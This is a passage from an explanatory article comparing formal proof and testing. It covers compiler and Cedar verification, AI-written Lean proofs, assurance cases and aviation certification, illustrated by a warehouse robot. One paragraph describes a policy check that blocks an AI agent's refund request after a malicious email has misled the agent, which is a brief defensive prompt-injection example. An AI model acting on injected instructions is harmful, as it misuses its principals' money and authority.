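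Ruling out wrong answers requires a fuller specification. For zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, the team used RFC 1950, the public standard for the format, and Claude proved that the code conforms to it. The programming language Python has no such document. The team had Claude write an interpreter for part of the language and prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To check the description itself, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the rest, which would be at most about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

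### Testing software that people have proved correct

Another way to compare the methods is to test a program that already has a proof. If the tests find bugs, the location of those bugs shows what the proof did not cover.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert, the C compiler with a proof in Rocq. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. The team compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. Every correct compilation of such a program prints the same number, so if the numbers differ, the team can tell that at least one compiler is wrong without knowing the right number in advance.

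In three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert at first, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified front end. But in early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith found no mistranslations, despite about six years of processor time spent testing it.

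Two of the CompCert bugs came from its description of the PowerPC processor. To reserve a large block of memory, the compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for this number, which must therefore be between −32,768 and 32,767. The formal description didn't include that limit, so the proof assumed a processor that accepts numbers outside this range. In this case the assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected the number, so no faulty program ran.

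CompCert performs fewer and simpler optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which accounts for some of its better record. But Csmith found bugs in the optimisation stage of all the other compilers it tested, and none in CompCert's, which is covered by proofs.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three systems that keep data consistent across several servers (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, which are usually the most difficult part of such a system.

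- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocol to the network, the disk and the users. In one, a server that crashed while replacing the file with its saved state could lose its data.
- Three were in specifications. One did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once.
- Two were in the verification tools. One tool could report success when the prover underneath it had crashed.

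The team used these bugs to build tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and the tests can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Such tests are a good use of limited testing resources, because random tests of the verified protocol itself would probably find few bugs.

The later test of lean-zip, the compression program written in Lean, had much the same outcome, since both bugs were outside the proofs. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* quotes the main theorem, which is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing what lean-zip has compressed gives back the original. The theorem doesn't cover files that lean-zip didn't compress, such as the malformed archive that crashed the program.

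### Testing production code against a proved version

Amazon's access language Cedar combines proof and testing by design. A company writes rules about who may do what, and Cedar uses them to allow or deny each request. For the warehouse, one rule might permit technicians to change a robot's speed limit, and another might forbid anyone from changing it while the robot is carrying a load. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

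*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team keeps two versions of Cedar's core. The team proves theorems about a short, readable version in Lean, for instance that a request is always denied when a "forbid" rule applies. Customers use a fast version in Rust. To check that the two versions agree, the team uses *differential testing*, in which a program generates random rules and requests, runs them through both versions and compares the answers. For parts with no Lean version, the team tests general properties on random inputs, such as that printing a rule as text and reading it back should give the same rule.

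While writing the proofs, the team found four bugs, all in the validator, which checks a rule before anyone uses it and is meant to reject mistakes such as comparing a number with text. Random testing found 21 more bugs in various parts of Cedar. The two methods searched different things, so these counts don't show that testing is five times as effective. The proofs could expose mistakes only in the design as written in Lean, and differential testing would have missed those mistakes if the Rust code had copied them. Random testing could find mistakes anywhere in the Rust code, including parts that the proofs didn't cover.

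The proved Lean version also makes the tests more useful. A test needs a correct answer to compare with, and the Lean version can compute one for as many random requests as the team generates. If the Rust version gives a different answer, an engineer has a specific request to investigate. The theorems still don't strictly apply to the Rust code, because the two versions could differ in rare cases even if they agree on every test.

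In December 2025, Amazon introduced a feature in AgentCore, its service for AI agents, that checks each tool call against Cedar rules before it goes through. For example, a company could let a support agent issue refunds of up to $100 but no more. The check runs outside the language model, so even if a malicious email misleads the agent into requesting a $5,000 refund, the request fails. The proofs support the claim that Cedar applies the rules as written, but they don't help if someone typed $10,000 instead of $100, or if the real problem is $100 refunds going to the wrong people.

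Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, started from the implementation instead. Cedar's designers could state what the language should do, but Python has no precise definition, and in practice CPython's behaviour serves as one. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's C functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and only then attempted proofs about it. A second agent then reviewed the result.

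One function computes how many numbers there are from lo up to, but not including, hi in steps of a given size. For positive steps it is

1 + (hi − 1 − lo)/step,

where the division drops any remainder. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. In C, these numbers wrap round past 2^64, whereas Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no upper limit. The copy therefore uses special operations that wrap in the same way. Without them, it would give the right answer in extreme cases where the C code might not, and a proof about the copy could hide an overflow.

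So far 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, have passed the review. The work has led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but around 55 let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory. Many occur in unusual situations, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching it.

Comparing the copy with the original only checks whether they match, so it could not have found these bugs, which a faithful copy also has. The agents find them when they try to prove that a function behaves sensibly in every case and can't. In Cedar, the comparison does find bugs, because the team has already proved that the Lean version has the properties they want.

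### Found, missed and spent

| System and method | Found or proved | Missed or left open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control models (Nejati and colleagues): guided testing | 40 violations | No proofs; three violations appeared in only 1 search of 30 | Nearly 3 hours of computing per requirement |
| Control models: model checking | 23 violations, 41 proofs | 17 violations that testing found | Seconds when it succeeded, up to 2.6 hours when it didn't |
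| C programs (Beyer and Lemberger): six test generators | 887 of 1,490 faults | 603 faults, including all 307 in device drivers | Up to 15 minutes per program and tool |
| C programs: four model checkers | 1,092 of 1,490 faults | 398 faults, of which test generators found 84 | Up to 15 minutes per program and tool |
| Handover robot (Webster and colleagues): model checking, simulation and experiment | Disagreements that exposed inaccurate models or requirements | Anything that all three got wrong in the same way | Three descriptions of the system and of each requirement |
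| Open-source libraries (Anthropic): proofs by Claude | No crashes from 239 entry points; hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed | Wrong answers without a crash, timing faults, other processors | A few weeks; 180 million lines of proof |
| CompCert (Yang, Chen and colleagues): random programs | Bugs in the front end and the processor description | No mistranslation found in the 2011 version, which doesn't prove there were none | About six years of processor time |
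| Verified distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues): review and testing | 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols | The automatic tests detect only 13 of the 16 | Expert review of three systems |
| Cedar (Disselkoen and colleagues): proofs about the Lean version | 4 bugs in the validator | Bugs that exist only in the Rust code | A second version to write and maintain |
| Cedar: random testing of the Rust code | 21 bugs | Rare differences that no random request has triggered | Little per test once the Lean version exists |
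| CPython (Andrews and Zhang): Lean copies, tests and proofs | 418 bug reports | The 84% of CPython not yet covered | 613,318 lines of Lean, written by AI agents |

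## Combining the evidence and judging whether it is enough

The robot's builders now have a model-checked decision program, a static analysis of the source code, proofs about the training code and the network, and logs of test runs. None of these results alone shows that the robot is safe near people. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) describes certification as examining an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. Engineers call the written argument an *assurance case*. It splits a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each rests on a proof, a test or an assumption. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose developers broke down its mission this way using Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram.

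The argument that the evidence is enough can matter more than the results. In *Formal Methods and DO-178C*, Cofer (2012) caricatures a submission to an aviation regulator in which the applicant explains why the tool is acceptable and why 1,000 tests are enough, and then "almost incidentally" gives the test results.

### From separate results to one argument

Before anyone has reviewed it, the evidence for the robot might look like this:

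| Requirement | Method | Exact artefact checked | Assumptions | Test or monitor for each assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot slows or stops within two steps (0.1 seconds) of an obstacle appearing. | Model checking | Repaired formal model, revision 14 | (a) The code matches the model. (b) A message arrives every 50 milliseconds. | (a) Trace checking of logged runs. (b) A monitor stops the robot if the latest message is more than 0.1 seconds old. |
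| No program reads outside an array or divides by zero. | Sound static analysis | C source code, revision 212 | The compiler preserves this property. | Tests of the compiled program on the robot's processor |
| The training code averages gradients correctly for every batch size. | Theorem proving | Lean version of the averaging loop | The training code matches the Lean version. | Comparison of both versions on random batches of many sizes |
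| The network orders at most 0.5 metres per second for distances from 0 to 2 metres. | Neural-network verifier | Weights file, revision 9, in exact arithmetic | (a) The robot runs these weights. (b) Rounding doesn't push the speed over the limit. | (a) A check of the file at start-up. (b) Tests on the robot's processor near 2 metres. |
| The commanded speed is at most 0.5 metres per second whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres. | Proof by hand from the other results | Written design, revision 5 | (a) The sensor is wrong by at most 0.6 metres. (b) The latest message is at most 0.1 seconds old. (c) Nothing approaches faster than 4 metres per second. (d) No obstacle first comes into view closer than 2.4 metres. | (a) Tests against measured distances. (b) The message-age monitor. (c) A monitor on the reported approach speed. (d) A survey of the warehouse for blind corners. |

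The 2.4 metres in the last row allow for the 0.4 metres an obstacle can travel before the robot receives a message about it.

Every row in the table could be correct and the argument would still fail, because the network result doesn't cover every case the final proof needs. The verifier checked inputs up to 2 metres, treating them as true distances, but the network receives the sensor's estimate. When an obstacle is within 2 metres, that estimate can be almost 3 metres, and no row limits the speed for readings between 2 and 3 metres.

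To find such gaps, an engineer has to check that the conclusion of each result implies the premise of the next. A proof assistant can check this too, because it is an ordinary logical step. If the decision program caps the speed at 0.5 whenever d < 3, a proof about the cap can replace the network result and supply the premise that the next result needs.

Some parts of an argument are only statistical. ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, combines them with proofs by a simple rule. Suppose tests show that one component meets its contract in at least a share p₁ of runs, and another in at least p₂. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), so both succeed in at least

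p₁ + p₂ − 1

of runs. If the robot's distance reading is good enough in 99.9% of runs and its braking in 99%, both are good enough in at least 98.9%. The confidence levels multiply, so two results with 95% confidence give about 90%, provided that the engineers obtained them independently. An argument with 20 such parts, each at 99% with 95% confidence, supports only 80% with 36% confidence. It therefore helps to have few statistical parts.

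A proof that Lean accepts counts as certain in this scheme, even if it proves the wrong theorem, so it doesn't weaken the total. The statistical results hold only for the simulated system.

### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer who can't repeat the work can still expose many weak arguments with six questions. The order is useful because a bad answer to one question can make the later questions irrelevant. For example, if the robot runs different weights from those the verifier checked, it hardly matters who reviewed the specification.

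1. Is the checked version the deployed version? The builders should be able to compute a fingerprint of the weights file on the robot (a short number that depends on every byte) and match it to the one in the verifier's log. Aviation has a similar rule for software that technicians load into installed equipment. In the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator asks for a way to verify the part number after loading, and for protection against corrupted or partial loading. A bad answer is "It's the same network, we only converted it to another format."

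2. Who reviewed the specification? In a cockpit-display project that Cofer describes, engineers stored each English requirement beside its formal version, and independent reviewers checked that the two agreed. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, ask that the formal version be conservative, which means that any program that satisfies it also satisfies the English one. Bad answers are "the person who wrote the proof" and "Lean accepted it." ScenicProver generates each theorem directly from the contract, so an AI that writes the proof can't weaken the claim. Vin and colleagues had Claude Code write the proofs for their drone in a few minutes, but people still had to get the contracts right.

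3. Can its premises be met? An SMT solver can find an input that satisfies them all, but the reviewer should also ask for recorded runs in which they held. If the logs show gaps of 200 milliseconds between messages whenever two robots share a radio channel, a proof that assumes one every 50 milliseconds doesn't apply at busy times. "The proof went through immediately" is a bad answer, because that also happens when the premises contradict each other.

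4. What is trusted? A good answer is a list of programs, with their versions and a reason to trust each. "Nothing, because we proved it" is a bad one. In aviation, a tool has to go through *qualification*, its own programme of checks, if engineers rely on its output without verifying it. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that the effort depends on what the tool could do wrong. A code generator can insert an error into the aircraft's software, while a verifier can only miss one. Qualification also applies only to the project in which a team obtained it. According to NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies*, formal-methods tools have rarely gone through this process, so the agency paid for a simulated qualification of a model checker. Independent checking of the output can make qualification unnecessary. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, applies this principle to AI-based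 tools, which would seem to include a language model whose proofs a separate program checks.

5. What was only tested? The reviewer needs the number of tests, their conditions and their results. "The system is 95% verified" is a bad answer because the figure might count lines of code, and the other 5% might be the program that reads the sensor.

6. What happens after retraining or a compiler update? For modified software, the FAA asks for a *change impact analysis*, which establishes what changed, what the change affects and which checks to repeat. A bad answer is "The architecture is the same, so the proof still holds."

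For the robot with the speed cap, a change impact analysis might give:

| Change | Repeat | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Any verification of the network, and tests of how well it drives | Model checking, the proof about the cap, and static analysis if the weights are in a separate file |
| New compiler version | Tests on the robot's processor, and rounding bounds if the order of additions has changed | Results about formal models and source code |
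| New distance sensor | Tests of its error and timing, and the final proof with the new numbers | Results about code that hasn't changed |
| Another warehouse | The survey of blind corners, and tests of radio reception and approach speeds | Results about the code |

Without the cap, every retraining would require a new proof before the robot could drive.

### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada mainly use DO-178C, a 2011 document, to approve airliner software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Each level has a list of objectives that developers must meet, and a supplement called DO-333 covers how to meet them with formal methods. The FAA recognises both documents as an acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only one.

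DO-333 allows only sound methods, and developers have to justify every assumption. AdaCore, which sells proof tools, says that formal analysis can then replace some reviews and tests, including most tests of the compiled program, but not those that show it works with the target computer. Brown and colleagues, who helped to draft DO-333, were more cautious in 2010. They wrote that testing would always be mandatory and would remain the primary way to verify the compiled program. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software user group, which has no regulatory authority, adds that using proof changes how developers show that they have verified enough, but not the objectives for the compiled program.

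Airbus used proof in this way before DO-333 existed, by special agreement with the certification authorities. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how the company replaced some unit tests with *unit proofs* for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. During detailed design, an engineer writes a contract for each function. Once the function is written in C, a proof tool tries to prove that it meets its contract. Airbus still tests the integrated software, including its timing and behaviour on the hardware, because the higher-level requirements are in ordinary language. Engineers also analyse the compiler's output, because the proofs cover only the source code. Even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, in particular because it made maintenance easier.

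The cockpit-display project instead used a model checker to compare the design models with the high-level requirements, and found 98 errors. Engineers then tested the automatically generated source code with conventional tests.

Developers who use proof also need a substitute for *structural coverage*, a measure of which parts of the code the tests have run. If no test runs a certain line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 has four other checks. For the robot, they would be:

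- Every requirement has a proof, and somebody has justified its assumptions.
- The requirements give an output for every input. A speed table with entries for "1 to 3 metres" and "above 3.5 metres" fails this check because it has no entry for 3.2.
- Each output depends only on the inputs that it should. If the speed changes with the battery's charge and no requirement mentions the battery, either a requirement is missing or the code is wrong.
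- No code lacks a requirement. Engineers have to look for leftovers, such as an old test mode, by review or other informal analysis, because a sound tool would raise too many false alarms.

The 2010 draft required developers who couldn't show that their requirements were complete to go back to measuring structural coverage. The final supplement is still hard to apply without examples, so NASA commissioned some. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one flight guidance system.

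All of this suits software that engineers derive step by step from requirements. EASA points out that a learned component's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully in that way. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on a separate standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, and a draft was open for comment until mid-September. In early December 2026, the standard is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning.

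EASA is preparing rules of its own, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's summary of its work in September 2026 doesn't list that proposal as published. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and to automation with no human present. Until these documents are final, a manufacturer that wants to put a trained network in a safety-critical role has to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence will count.

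Proof can be part of that evidence. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The methods provided evidence for several of EASA's objectives, including robustness and intended behaviour. The network supports maintenance on the ground, so it was an easier case than a network that helps to fly the aircraft.

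### Road vehicles, medical devices and rail

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It calls for an assurance argument about the AI system, and manufacturers use it alongside ISO 26262, the general standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four safety levels but doesn't require it.

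The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device, such as retraining its model, before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes, how it will test them and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The guidance doesn't require formal proof, but a verifier that runs after every retraining would fit naturally into a plan.

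Rail engineers have used proof for decades. They used the B method, a proof-based technique, to develop the safety-critical software for Paris's driverless Métro line 14, which opened in 1998. The European standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, "highly recommended" formal proof at its two highest safety levels. This experience is with conventional control software, so it is a better precedent for the robot's decision program than for its network.

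### Spending a limited budget

EASA wants the effort to match the risk and how much people rely on the AI. Builders therefore need a rough estimate of which failures are likely before they choose what to prove. Suppose the robot's sensor misses a person once in 1,000 encounters, and a rounding error takes the network over its speed limit once in 10 million. Proving that the rounding error can't happen lowers the combined failure rate by about 0.01%, while adding a second sensor that halves the misses lowers it by about half.

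Proof is most worthwhile for short, critical code that rarely changes and has an exact requirement. The robot's speed cap and stop order fit this description. Proof is also worthwhile where errors can go unnoticed, so the code that averages gradients is a good candidate in a company that trains many networks. For the robot alone, that proof could wait, because the speed cap limits the harm a badly trained network can do.

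Automatic analysis that takes little effort is worth running on all the code, even if it leaves some properties unproved. The aircraft maker Dassault tried this on flight-control software for its business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. The software had to satisfy a few hundred assertions, mostly limits on the range of a value, even with abnormal inputs. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, leaving the rest for deductive proof, which takes more work.

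The sensor, the brakes, the floor and the behaviour of people can only be tested and monitored. The monitors must be tested too, since one that never raises an alarm may be broken. Farrell and colleagues report that the developers of the robotic arm for space debris injected faults to confirm that their monitors could detect them.

With 20 working days, the robot's builders might divide their time like this:

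| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the specification and checking its premises | 2 |
| Static analysis, including sorting true alarms from false ones | 3 |
| Model checking the message handling and proving the cap | 4 |
| Testing the sensor and brakes | 8 |
| Building and testing the monitors | 3 |

More than half of the time goes to testing and monitoring, because the argument depends most on the sensor, which no proof covers. If the builders added a second, independent sensor, they could move some of that time elsewhere.

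### Does certification by proof breed false confidence?

A certificate that mentions mathematical proof may make people overconfident. A manager who hears that the robot is "verified" may assume that the sensor was verified too. A team may cut tests that would have exposed errors the proof doesn't cover, or stop questioning a specification once the code provably meets it.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

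Aviation's record supports this worry to some extent. Moy and Ledinot report that from 1992, when the previous version of DO-178 appeared, to 2013, nobody attributed a death to airliner software failing to implement its requirements. Developers achieved this mainly with testing and review. If implementation errors cause so few accidents, proofs that rule them out address only a small part of the danger.

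Defenders of proof can reply that this record was very expensive. Moy and Ledinot put the cost of verification at up to seven times that of all other development, which few makers of warehouse robots or language models would pay. Moy and Ledinot also report that many people doubt that testing will be enough as aircraft software becomes more complex.

Another reply is that tests can mislead people just as easily. Anthropic's benchmarks looked normal while Claude was losing its most probable tokens. A formal proof has explicit premises that a reviewer can challenge one at a time, whereas a benchmark score doesn't come with a list of the conditions it depends on. DO-333 also limits the credit given to a proof by requiring developers to justify the assumptions, show that the requirements are complete and still test on the target computer.

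These replies work for a reviewer who reads the whole argument, but not for a buyer who sees only the word "verified". A better certificate for the robot would put the conditions next to the claim: the commanded speed stays at or below 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of an obstacle, provided that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.6 metres, messages are at most 0.1 seconds old, nothing approaches faster than 4 metres per second, and no obstacle first comes into view closer than 2.4 metres. A warehouse owner could then check, before buying the robot, whether any blind corners would break the last condition.
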